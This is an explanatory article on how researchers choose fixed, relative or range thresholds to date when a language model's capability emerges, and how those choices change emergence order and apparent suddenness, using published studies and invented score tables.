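# Relative performance thresholds for deciding when a capability emerges, and how they affect whether it looks sudden

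## What it means to say that a capability has emerged

A large language model is a program that predicts text and gains its abilities through training. In research on these models, emergence is the appearance of an ability that an earlier or smaller model lacked, such as adding two numbers or translating a word. To decide when an ability emerged, a researcher chooses a score that counts as having it and finds the crossing time, the point at which a model first reaches that score. Some researchers use a fixed threshold, which is the same score for every model, such as 50% accuracy. Others use a relative threshold, which is a set fraction of the best score each model ever reaches. The two rules can give quite different crossing times for the same data, and can even reverse the order in which two abilities emerge.

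### Scores, checkpoints and the chance level

In a test of three-digit addition, for example, the model reads "417 + 268 =" and has to continue with 685. Its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right, out of perhaps a thousand. Such tests usually use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so 684 and 12 both score zero. Giving partial credit for correct digits can change the shape of the results considerably, and researchers still argue over which kind of scoring to trust.

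The model's answers depend on its weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. These start at random values, and training changes them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in training, which grows with both the model's size and the quantity of text.

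Engineers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, partway through training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a family of openly available models with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints are close together over the first 512 training steps, then come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Anyone can run the addition test on all of them to see how the score changes during training.

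A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. The sum of two three-digit numbers can take about 1,800 values, so a blind guess is right less than 0.1% of the time, and a model that scores 25% has learned something about addition. A score of 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is no evidence of knowledge, because each question has four options and guessing would get about the same score.

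A model's crossing time also depends on how the model is prompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the addition of large numbers as its example of a sudden jump, and that jump came when people prompted models to work step by step.

### One training run, or many models

People speak of emergence in two settings. In one, a researcher plots a single model's score at each checkpoint against the amount of training so far. This plot is called a learning curve, and the crossing time on it is measured in training steps or tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, drew learning curves for 91 small tasks, all scored by exact match, in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, or roughly one for every 20 billion tokens.

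In the other setting, the researcher takes trained models of different sizes and plots their final scores against size or training compute, which gives a scaling curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many of these curves. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at the 13-billion-parameter model. Here the term "crossing time" refers to a model size.

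A learning curve and a scaling curve show different events, but they are connected because each point on a scaling curve is the last point of some model's learning curve. A crossing on one can therefore mislead about the other. Suppose that four models of increasing size all train for 100,000 steps, and that each, given enough training, would go from failing a task to solving it within a few thousand steps. The largest does so at step 70,000 and the next largest at step 90,000. The two smaller models would need 110,000 and 130,000 steps, so they never solve the task. Each increase in size brings the ability forward by a steady 20,000 steps, but the scaling curve shows a jump from nothing to a nearly perfect score between the second and third sizes. If training had continued to step 120,000, the jump would have been between the first and second sizes.

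The Pythia results roughly fit this pattern. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten existing Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. When the task was to continue a repeated string, larger models succeeded earlier in training on average. Some of the smallest models had not succeeded by the end of training, but every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters had.

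A checkpoint is also a poor substitute for a finished model. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on exactly 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same counts from a run of 160 billion tokens. On general language tasks, the finished 40-billion-token model scored 49.4% and the matching checkpoint 49.1%. Both were then given the same short further training and tested on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, with sixteen attempts at each problem. The finished model solved 18.0% of the problems at least once, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%. A researcher using a threshold of 15% would find the ability in the finished model but not in the checkpoint, although both had seen the same amount of text.

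Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the unfinished learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers lower it towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not been through that phase. Qi and colleagues tested two token budgets, and some scores were very low, so the size of the gap may not generalise, but its direction was the same in every comparison they reported.

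The size at which a capability seems to emerge can also depend on the random seed used in training. Most scaling curves show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size, on counting and on addition with more digits than the models had seen in training. The scaling curve for counting jumped with one seed and rose almost in a straight line with another. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not, so a curve with one run per size jumps wherever it passes from one cluster to the other. For addition, the first successful runs appeared at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeeded, and a single crossing on a scaling curve could fall anywhere in that range.

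### The definition of 2022

Most of the argument about emergence goes back to Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" described how new properties appear as systems grow, and applied it to scaling curves. On a plot of performance against scale, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs to well above random.

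*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most used definition in the academic literature, but finds no consensus on a precise one. Some researchers ask for evidence of a new mechanism inside the network instead of test scores. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly meant both, since they did not count abilities that improve gradually with scale.

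The definition also sets no minimum for how far above random a score must be before the ability counts as present. Wei and colleagues counted a rise to more than 20% above random on a test of truthfulness as emergence. They described GPT-3's score of about 55% on a two-choice test of word meaning as slightly above random and did not count it, partly because it failed to hold up on separate test questions. The threshold presumably lies somewhere between those cases, but they never specified it.

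To find out which kinds of task tend to emerge, they sorted all 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test suite, by hand. They conceded that the definition was "potentially subjective", because it depends on what counts as "near-random", and they labelled a task emergent only if two co-authors agreed. About 40 tasks fitted none of their categories, some because the scores were too noisy. This was a reasonable way to survey a new phenomenon, but it means that the scales in their summary table, such as 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition, are judgments about how a curve looks. Another reader could place some of them at the next smaller or larger model. The scale at which an ability emerges also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family beat random guessing where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 hardly did.

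Researchers who applied the term "emergence" to learning curves had to choose their own cut-offs. Baherwani and colleagues count an ability as emerged once the model gives the correct next token the highest probability. Liu and colleagues mark emergence at 50% accuracy in one plot and at 80% in their main comparison between models.

### Onset, adequacy and speed

Asking when a capability emerged can be a question about onset (when the ability first shows), adequacy (when it is good enough for some purpose) or speed (how fast the score rose in between). The invented learning curve below shows how much the answers can differ. In this example, a model trains for 120,000 steps, and at each checkpoint a researcher gives it 1,000 three-digit sums.

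| Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| up to 30,000 | 0% |
| 40,000 | 3% |
| 50,000 | 9% |
| 60,000 | 24% |
| 70,000 | 52% |
| 80,000 | 73% |
| 90,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 to 120,000 | 80% |

The onset is at 40,000 steps, when the model answers 30 of 1,000 addition problems correctly. That accuracy is very low, but guessing would get at most one right, so the model has begun to add.

Whether a model's performance is adequate depends on how much accuracy a person needs. Someone satisfied with 75% would say that this model acquired the ability at 90,000 steps, but an accountant who needs 99% would say that it never did, because the model's own maximum, the best score it reaches in the training observed, is 80%. Wei and colleagues allow for this case when they note that an ability can emerge and then level off below the performance people want.

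Measuring how quickly a capability emerges takes at least two checkpoints. One common measure is the rise width, the amount of training between the points where a model first reaches a low and a high fraction of its own maximum score. With fractions of 10% and 90%, the two scores in this example are 8% and 72%. The model first reaches them at 50,000 and 80,000 steps, so the rise width is 30,000 steps, or a quarter of the run. Whether that counts as sudden depends on what it is compared with.

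A relative threshold of half the maximum score would date the emergence of addition to 70,000 steps, where the score first passes 40%. This is a usable marker for the middle of the rise, but the rise began 30,000 steps earlier, and a score of 52% would satisfy few users. Confusion starts when a researcher measures the onset, the midpoint or a useful level of performance and a reader takes it for one of the others. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stating that the order in which tasks become feasible matters for their purpose and the sharpness of the rise does not.

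### What rests on a crossing time

The best-known claims about emergence concern surprise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "emergent capabilities" for sudden jumps and warns that they make planning hard, because it is difficult to anticipate when a strategically important ability will arrive. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. That disagreement is partly about models and partly about measurement. For example, someone who checked only whether the invented curve had reached 75% accuracy would report that the ability was absent at 80,000 steps and present at 90,000, and would miss 40,000 steps of visible progress.

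Claims about learning order depend even more directly on crossing times, because emergence order is the ranking of tasks by when they cross the threshold. Using fixed thresholds, Liu and colleagues found that models from different families learn tasks in much the same order, with copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 means identical order. With relative thresholds, the agreement between models dropped substantially, though the models and test scores were the same.

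A mistake could do the most harm in early warning. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than the same ability arriving by predictable steps. Liu and colleagues suggest using a stable learning order to check, during training, whether a model is running ahead of schedule. How much notice such a check gives depends on the threshold that triggers the alarm. If the invented curve tracked a dangerous skill that became usable at 75% accuracy, an alarm at the first clear departure from chance would leave 50,000 steps to act, and an alarm at 50% accuracy would leave 20,000. An alarm at half of the model's own maximum could not be triggered during the run, because nobody knows that maximum until training is over.

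## Choosing the rule: a fixed score or a fraction of the maximum

To get a crossing time from a learning curve, a researcher needs a condition that each checkpoint either meets or fails. Let a(t) be the score at checkpoint t, M the model's own maximum on the task and c the chance level, all written as fractions between 0 and 1. The crossing time is the first t that meets the chosen condition:

- Fixed threshold: a(t) ≥ θ, where θ is the same number for every model.
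- Relative threshold: a(t) ≥ αM, where α is a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9.
- Range threshold: a(t) ≥ c + α(M − c), where α is the share of the distance from guessing to the model's best score.

### The three rules on the same scores

Suppose one model takes two tests during training. One is an exam with four options per question, so c is 0.25. The other asks the model to copy a string of random letters, which nobody gets right by guessing, so c is practically zero. The scores are invented.

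| Training steps | Exam | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 27% | 11% |
| 30,000 | 31% | 38% |
| 40,000 | 38% | 74% |
| 50,000 | 46% | 91% |
| 60,000 | 53% | 96% |
| 70,000 | 58% | 98% |
| 80,000 | 60% | 98% |

With θ and α both set to 0.5, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Exam: score required | Exam: crossing time | Copying: score required | Copying: crossing time |
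|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 60,000 | 50% | 40,000 |
| Relative | 30% | 30,000 | 49% | 40,000 |
| Range | 42.5% | 50,000 | 49% | 40,000 |

The model's exam score crosses the three thresholds at different times, and the choice of threshold determines whether copying or the exam counts as emerging first. Copying comes first under the fixed and range thresholds, but the exam comes first under the relative threshold because it requires a score of only 30%, five percentage points above guessing.

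For copying, the rules agree because M is close to 1. When θ and α are the same number, the fixed threshold is higher than the relative one by α(1 − M), which is one percentage point for copying and 20 for the exam. A researcher whose tasks all end near 100% will usually get the same dates from either rule, unless the threshold is high on the plateau, where the curve is almost flat. At 97%, the fixed rule requires a copying score of 97% and the relative rule 95.1%. These levels are less than two points apart, but the curve reaches the fixed threshold at 70,000 steps and the relative one at 60,000.

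The range threshold is higher than the relative threshold by (1 − α)c. On the exam, the difference is 12.5 points when α is 0.5 and 2.5 points when α is 0.9, so the correction for guessing matters most at low fractions. A relative threshold can fall below the chance level if the fraction is low enough.

### The range threshold and child word learning

The range threshold has a precedent in research on how children learn words. Developmental psychologists ask parents which words their children say, and define a word's age of acquisition as the age when half of children say it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this halfway mark to language models. They trained two recurrent networks (an older design) and two transformers (the design behind today's large language models) for a million steps each, and tracked 611 words from a standard checklist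 for parents.

Chang and Bergen's score was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to the model. If the model gives a word probability P in a place where it occurs, its surprisal there is −log₂ P, in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits, so surprisal falls as the model improves. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in text they had kept out of training.

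They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's scores and found where it crossed the midpoint between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. This is a range threshold with α = 0.5, except that the score has to fall to the threshold instead of rising to it.

For example, a model that starts by guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens has a surprisal of 15 bits. If its surprisal for some word eventually falls to 5 bits, the halfway mark is 10 bits. The word then counts as acquired when the model typically gives it a probability of only about one in a thousand, although that probability will end up at one in 32.

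The rule does allow for how predictable each word can become. Some words are hard to guess from context even for someone who knows the language well. With a fixed threshold of 6 bits, a word whose surprisal never fell below 7 bits would count as never learned, and the ranking of words would partly reflect how predictable they are. Chang and Bergen chose the minimum as an analogue of an adult's understanding of the word.

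The comparison with children is loose because the 50% in child studies is a share of children, whereas the 50% here is one model's progress on one word. The models also differed from children in how much word frequency mattered. Frequency in the training text explained more than 90% of the variation in when the models acquired a word, compared with about 1% for the equivalent figure in children.

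### Three studies that used a fraction of the best score

In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule, which does not adjust for chance performance, to compare different kinds of knowledge in one model. They retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words, and tested about 62 checkpoints from a run of a million updates on grammar, facts, common sense and simple reasoning. For each test, they reported how many updates the model needed to reach 90%, 95% and 97% of its best score.

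The model learned grammar early, reaching the 97% level on one set of grammar tests after 20% of the training run and on another, BLiMP, after 36%. Each BLiMP question pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one the better score, so guessing earns 50%. The model needed more than half of the run to reach the 97% level on most tests of facts and common sense, and it hardly learned many of the reasoning tasks at all. The general order held when the researchers retrained the model on different kinds and amounts of text.

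Liu, Wang and colleagues define their measure as a share of the maximum score, but at one point they describe it as a share of the improvement, which would be closer to a range threshold. At such a high fraction, the two thresholds would be only 1.5 points apart even on a two-choice test.

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, raised the fraction to 98%. They retrained XLM-R, which learns from text in 100 languages. At each of 39 checkpoints, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations to see what information about each language was available.

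In every language tested, the model needed no more than 20,000 of the 1.5 million updates to reach 98% of its best score for identifying which words are grammatically linked. In most languages, it needed more than 100,000 to reach the same percentage for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 13 languages that had all the tests, 12 followed the same order, from simple grammar to sentence meaning. When a classifier trained on one language had to work in another, only about 21% of language pairs followed that order.

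Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, asked whether separately trained models learn in the same order. They trained 48 GPT-2 models, each with a different random seed, and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of sentence pairs. A model's crossing time on a test was the number of steps it took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on that test. Final accuracy is lower than the maximum if the score falls late in training, as it did for some languages in Blevins and colleagues' model.

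For each model, Evanson and colleagues ranked the tests by crossing time, then compared the rankings of every pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.743, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings produced a correlation that high. This is good evidence of a shared order among models that differ only in their seeds. The ranking includes only the 64 tests on which all 48 models ended above chance and leaves out the other 32.

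### What a fraction of the maximum can show

The main argument for a relative threshold is that a model can score higher on some tasks than on others. Blevins and colleagues' model reached at least 88% in every language on linked words, but never more than 62.9% on sentence meaning. A fixed threshold of 80% would give no date for sentence meaning. If the threshold were low enough for both tasks, the model might pass it on linked words near the very start of training. A threshold of 98% of the model's best score on each task gives both tasks a date, and the dates show how long the model took to get close to its own limit.

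A relative threshold also separates how fast a model learns from how well it ends up performing. Two languages can have the same crossing time even if the model ends at 78% in one and 98% in the other. This helps an engineer who wants to know when further training will bring little improvement on a task.

Every model passes a threshold set as a fraction of its own maximum score, because its best checkpoint always meets it. The rule therefore gives a date for the ability whether or not the model learned anything. In one of Liu, Wang and colleagues' reasoning tests, the model had to choose between words such as "never" and "always" in sentences like "A chicken has horns". It scored best before training began and mostly declined from there, so any fraction of the maximum would date the ability to step zero.

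The same rule can also require very different scores. When Blevins and colleagues tested whether their model could identify the type of grammatical link between two words, its best score was 54.7% in the weakest language and 93.3% in the strongest. The 98% rule therefore requires 53.6% in the first and 91.4% in the second. Knowing when the model reaches either threshold doesn't tell us whether it is good enough for any purpose.

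Liu, Wang and colleagues state that they define "learn the task" relative to the best performance they observed. This caveat is easily lost when someone quotes only the date. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared fixed and relative thresholds across models in 2026, and they warn that a weak model may reach a relative threshold early without meaningful competence.

The time at which a score crosses a threshold near its maximum is also a poor guide to when learning began. Evanson and colleagues sorted their tests into early, middle and late groups by crossing time, and found that 95% of the tests were improving within the first 300 steps. The late group started improving at about the same time as the early group, but improved more slowly.

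To compare models with children, Evanson and colleagues switched to a fixed threshold and counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55%. Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three skills tested in the same order as children. The comparison required a yes-or-no judgment on whether a learner had each skill, and that judgment cannot be made from a threshold set as a share of final accuracy.

Even so, reaching a fixed threshold doesn't show that a model has learned the skill. On the hardest of the three skills, matching a verb to its subject across a relative clause, the models scored above 55% overall but stayed at or below chance on sentences where another noun nearby suggested the wrong verb form. They had apparently learned a shortcut that works when the nearby noun agrees with the subject.

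### Fixed thresholds in recent work

Several studies from 2026 use fixed thresholds, mostly because they compare models or groups of examples that ought to meet the same standard. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested whether a model learns language faster if it first trains on formal logic. They trained one model on about 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They report that it reached an average of 80% on 17 small language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training.

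A relative threshold would have hidden part of this advantage. The model with logic training finished at an average of 87.4% and the ordinary model at 77.3%, so a threshold of 90% of final accuracy would have required 78.7% from the better model and only 69.6% from the other. The fixed rule also has a limit, because a model can reach the threshold and later lose the ability. The ordinary model ended below 80%, so if both numbers refer to the same average, it must have reached the threshold and then fallen back below it.

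Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also used 80%, but to compare two groups of examples within one model. They divided BLiMP sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. They then measured how many training steps later the model reached 80% accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases than on the familiar ones. The model reached 80% on the familiar phrases first in all five areas of grammar in their main analysis. The difference in steps is easy to interpret because both groups have to reach the same score.

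Muckatira and colleagues chose 80% because it is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and because the models could reach it within the 2,000 training steps studied. That is a reasonable basis, but it meant dropping tests on which the model never reached 80%. They also dropped tests on which the model was already doing well in the first few hundred steps. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%. The results of both studies therefore come from tasks that small models can learn fairly well, and may not hold for harder ones.

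*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) uses a threshold of 50% accuracy, which the model must maintain for three checkpoints in a row. The study tested eight simple tasks, including sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty and in six model sizes, and 142 of the 144 combinations met the condition. Billa describes 50% as a practical choice with a clear meaning, since the model is then right more often than not. The meaning is less clear for the parity task, which asks whether a row of bits has odd or even parity, because guessing gets about half of the answers right.

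Billa also tried a midpoint threshold on log-probability, which is surprisal with the sign reversed. The models reached this midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than they reached 50% accuracy, and their accuracy at the midpoint was typically between 0% and 15%. This suggests that halfway marks like Chang and Bergen's are weak evidence that a model can produce the right answer, though they can be a sound way to order words by learning speed.

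Another advantage of a fixed threshold is that a researcher can choose it before seeing any results. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) dates each fact by its crossing time, the first checkpoint after which the model's margin in favour of the correct answer stays above a level set before the evaluation.

The study then predicts these times before training starts, using counts of short word sequences in the training text. The error was 0.77 to 0.96 doublings of training time, compared with 0.98 to 2.20 for a baseline that predicted the same time for every fact, so the gain was large in some tests and slight in others. A relative threshold would not work for this forecast because M is not yet known.

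Baherwani and colleagues avoid choosing a number by counting an ability as present when the correct next token is the most probable one. Their threshold is in effect the probability of the most likely wrong token. The correct token might need a probability of only 10% if the rest is spread over many tokens, but almost 50% if most of the rest is on a single wrong one.

### Rules that use no set level

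Some researchers look for a change in the shape of the curve instead of a particular score. The simplest such rule picks the interval with the largest gain per training step, and it needs neither M nor c. In the invented scores above, that interval is from 40,000 to 50,000 steps for the exam and from 30,000 to 40,000 for copying.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) combines a fixed threshold with a minimum gain over the starting score. It tracks how well a classifier can recognise 35 categories of words from the part of a Pythia model that turns its internal state into scores for the next token. A category's onset is the first of three checkpoints in a row where accuracy is at least 55% and at least five points above its starting value.

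In the 160-million-parameter model, all the onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000. For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints fell in the same period. Each would have had about a 10% chance of falling there at random. Because the two measures agree, the early onsets are unlikely to be a product of the chosen threshold. However, Pythia's early checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so the largest gain between neighbours is not always the fastest gain per step.

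Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use a rule that other researchers have described as picking the steepest slope, but which does something else. They choose the point t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ a chosen distance, such as 5,000 steps. The expression takes the gain just after t and subtracts the gain just before it. It is largest where the curve speeds up most, which is usually near the start of a rise. On the exam scores, with Δ at 10,000 steps, the answer is 30,000 steps, where the gain goes from four points to seven. The steepest part of the curve comes later.

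Chen and colleagues applied this rule to BERT, another model that learns by filling in hidden words. They found a break in how closely the model's attention followed grammatical links between words, and a later break in its accuracy on BLiMP. The rule suits questions about which change began first. The choice of Δ still matters, because a small value picks up noise and a large one blurs short rises.

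Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fit three connected line segments to the curve and take the first bend as the point of emergence. Induction heads are parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely when A appears again. The paper uses three segments because the score for this behaviour usually stays low for a while, rises quickly and levels off.

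The fit gives the start of the rise and its slope as separate numbers, which a single threshold cannot do. Suppose two curves both leave zero at step 1,000, and one rises twice as fast as the other. If the faster one reaches a score of 0.4 at step 1,400, the slower one reaches it at step 1,800. A threshold of 0.4 would make the slower model appear to start later, although both started at the same step.

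When Aoyama and colleagues increased the number of text sequences in each training update, the bend came after fewer updates, with no clear change in slope. When they increased the share of passages containing repeated word pairs, the slope became steeper, with no clear change in the position of the bend. With a threshold alone, both changes could have looked like earlier emergence.

However, a three-segment fit will place a bend on almost any curve, including one where nothing emerged. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models that saw only 4, 8 or 16 tokens of text at a time. Their scores looked high because attention spread at random over so few tokens often lands on the right one. The researchers simulated random attention and excluded these models because they scored no higher than the simulation.

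## Setting the chance level and the maximum

A relative threshold depends on the maximum M, and a range threshold also depends on the chance level c. Researchers have to choose both numbers carefully, because a poor choice can put the date an ability emerged before training began, or change that date long after the model acquired the ability.

### Thresholds below the guessing score

If a model finishes at 55% on a two-choice test, a threshold of 90% of that score is 49.5%, which is below the 50% earned by guessing. An untrained model would typically meet this threshold, so the rule would count the skill as learned before training. Lower fractions make the problem worse. On a four-choice test with a maximum of 35%, half the maximum is 17.5%, far below the guessing score of 25%. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the range from the guessing score to the maximum avoids the problem. The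 halfway point on the four-choice test is then 30%, and the 90% point on the two-choice test is 54.5%.

A relative threshold αM is above the chance level c only if the model's maximum score M is greater than c/α. The table shows values of c/α.

| Fraction α | Two-choice test | Four-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.98 | 51.0% | 25.5% |

A threshold of half the maximum accuracy is useless on a two-choice test, because even a perfect model's threshold would be 50%, which is chance level. Dropping the tests that a model failed to learn helps only if the cut-off for final accuracy is high enough. Evanson and colleagues kept the tests on which every model finished above 50%. Their threshold was 90% of final accuracy, so guessing would meet it on any test where a model finished between 50% and 55.6%.

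The chance level can also be the wrong floor, because a model without a skill may score below it. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions of several multiple-choice tests by how well smaller models answered them. On the hardest groups, the smaller models' accuracy was close to zero. This is partly because the sorting groups together the questions those models got wrong, and partly because some questions have misleading wording. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one.

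Similarly, on the tests that Evanson and colleagues' models failed to learn, accuracy drifted from 50% towards zero, probably because the models favoured plural verbs. If a test ends at 20%, 90% of final accuracy is 18%, and a range threshold based on final accuracy is 23%. A model that starts at 50% meets both thresholds at step zero, so subtracting chance does not help here.

On other tests, a model can beat blind guessing without having the skill being tested. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with no options to choose from, so blind guessing should score about zero. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. A model can learn to do this from a few examples without doing any arithmetic. A safer value for c is the best score a model can get while ignoring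 the question.

### The best score or the last one

Some researchers set the threshold relative to the model's final score instead of its maximum, which can give an earlier date when the model forgets. Suppose a model's accuracy is 45% at 20,000 steps, 62% at 30,000, 80% at 40,000, 71% at 50,000 and 60% when training ends at 60,000. A threshold at 90% of the maximum is 72%, which the model reaches at 40,000 steps. A threshold at 90% of the final score is 54%, which it reaches at 30,000 steps. Using the final score can therefore give a model that forgets more an earlier date for the same rise in accuracy, which is hard to defend as a measure of learning.

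Forgetting also happens in real training runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tracked induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, in Pythia models. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the score for the part of the network responsible for induction reached 0.93, then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Using either score as the maximum would probably give the same crossing time, because the score jumped almost to its peak at about 2.1 billion tokens. The choice of maximum matters more when a score rises slowly or more than once. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' RoBERTa run, accuracy on a test of negation rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training and began to climb again near the end. On a curve like that, a small difference between the early and late peaks decides which counts as the maximum.

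The maximum can come before any training, as it did on the Always Never test in the same study. A range threshold then dates the skill to step zero as well, because the first checkpoint is also the best one. An untrained model may arbitrarily favor one word, and if that word is often the right answer, the model scores well by accident. On another test in the set, where the model compares the sizes of objects, it did no better than random guessing, so any date for that skill would come from small fluctuations around the guessing score.

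### Longer training changes past dates

A model's own maximum also depends on when training stops. The invented model in the first section reached 80% on three-digit addition by 100,000 steps and was still at 80% at 120,000. Suppose its developers train it for longer and accuracy rises to 83% at 140,000 steps, 88% at 160,000, 93% at 180,000 and 95% at 200,000. Some of the emergence dates change because the maximum is now 95% instead of 80%, even though the results from the first 120,000 steps are the same.

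| Rule | Score required, 120,000-step run | Crossing time | Score required, 200,000-step run | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 70% | 70% | 80,000 | 70% | 80,000 |
| 50% of the maximum | 40% | 70,000 | 47.5% | 70,000 |
| 90% of the maximum | 72% | 80,000 | 85.5% | 160,000 |

The longer run doubles the crossing time at 90% of the maximum. It also makes the rise look more gradual, since going from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes 100,000 steps, compared with 30,000 in the shorter run. A range threshold would not prevent this, because c is close to zero for addition, so the threshold moves with M in the same way.

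The length of the run barely affects when the curve crosses half its maximum, because the curve is steep there. If M increases by a small amount, the threshold rises by α times that amount, and the crossing is delayed by the rise in the threshold divided by the slope of the curve at that point. At 40% accuracy, the invented curve climbs 2.8 percentage points per 1,000 steps, so raising M by one point delays the half-maximum crossing by about 180 steps. At 76%, which is 95% of the original maximum, the curve climbs only 0.5 points per 1,000 steps, so the same increase in M delays the crossing by about 1,900 steps. A high fraction is therefore safe only if the curve has really levelled off, and a plateau is weak evidence of that, as the invented model shows.

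Published maxima also depend on how much training the researchers could do. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 models on 181 megabytes of text, and all 48 finished above chance on only 64 of the 96 tests. A larger, pretrained GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes, was above chance on 93. Liu, Wang and colleagues' retrained RoBERTa likewise scored noticeably lower than the original release on some tests. On one of these, 97% of the retrained model's best score was less than 97% of what a model of that design can reach.

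### Emergence points for forecasts

A forecast of when an ability will emerge needs a definition of emergence that does not depend on the maximum score the ability reaches. The same is true on a scaling curve, where the best score may come from a model that does not exist yet.

Wu and Lo chose their emergence points by eye. They plotted the accuracy of 56 public models against training compute and marked where accuracy began to rise sharply. The points were at about 3.2 × 10²² arithmetic operations for MMLU, 6.3 × 10²² for an arithmetic test and 2.0 × 10²³ for a test in Persian. They then tried to predict the increase in accuracy from the models below each point.

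Their method uses a score that changes more smoothly than accuracy. If p is the share of the probability on the listed options that goes to the right one, the score is −(1 − p)², averaged over questions. As compute increased towards the emergence point, scores on easy questions improved and then got worse, while scores on hard questions got worse and then improved. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Wu and Lo fitted a separate curve to each group, extended both past the emergence point, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. For MMLU, this predicted the coming rise, which a single S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed.

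This is a useful explanation of why a flat score can hide change, but it is only partly a forecast. Wu and Lo used the emergence point to choose which models to predict from, and they needed the larger models to find it. A forecaster without the larger models would not know how close the rise was. They also chose the shapes of the fitted curves after seeing the trends, and more flexible curves predicted poorly. When they lowered the cut-off, most forecasts kept their shape, but one version of the MMLU forecast failed once they left out the models closest to the emergence point. Three tests on which models improve steadily did not show the opposing trends, and Wu and Lo doubt that every emergent ability shows them.

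Snell and colleagues avoid judging by eye. They plot a task's score against the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, and fit a flat line that bends into a sloping one:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the loss, B is the level of the flat part, A is the slope after the bend, and E, the emergence point, is the loss at which the bend occurs. The formula contains no maximum, and the data determine the floor B, so the researcher does not have to assume a chance level.

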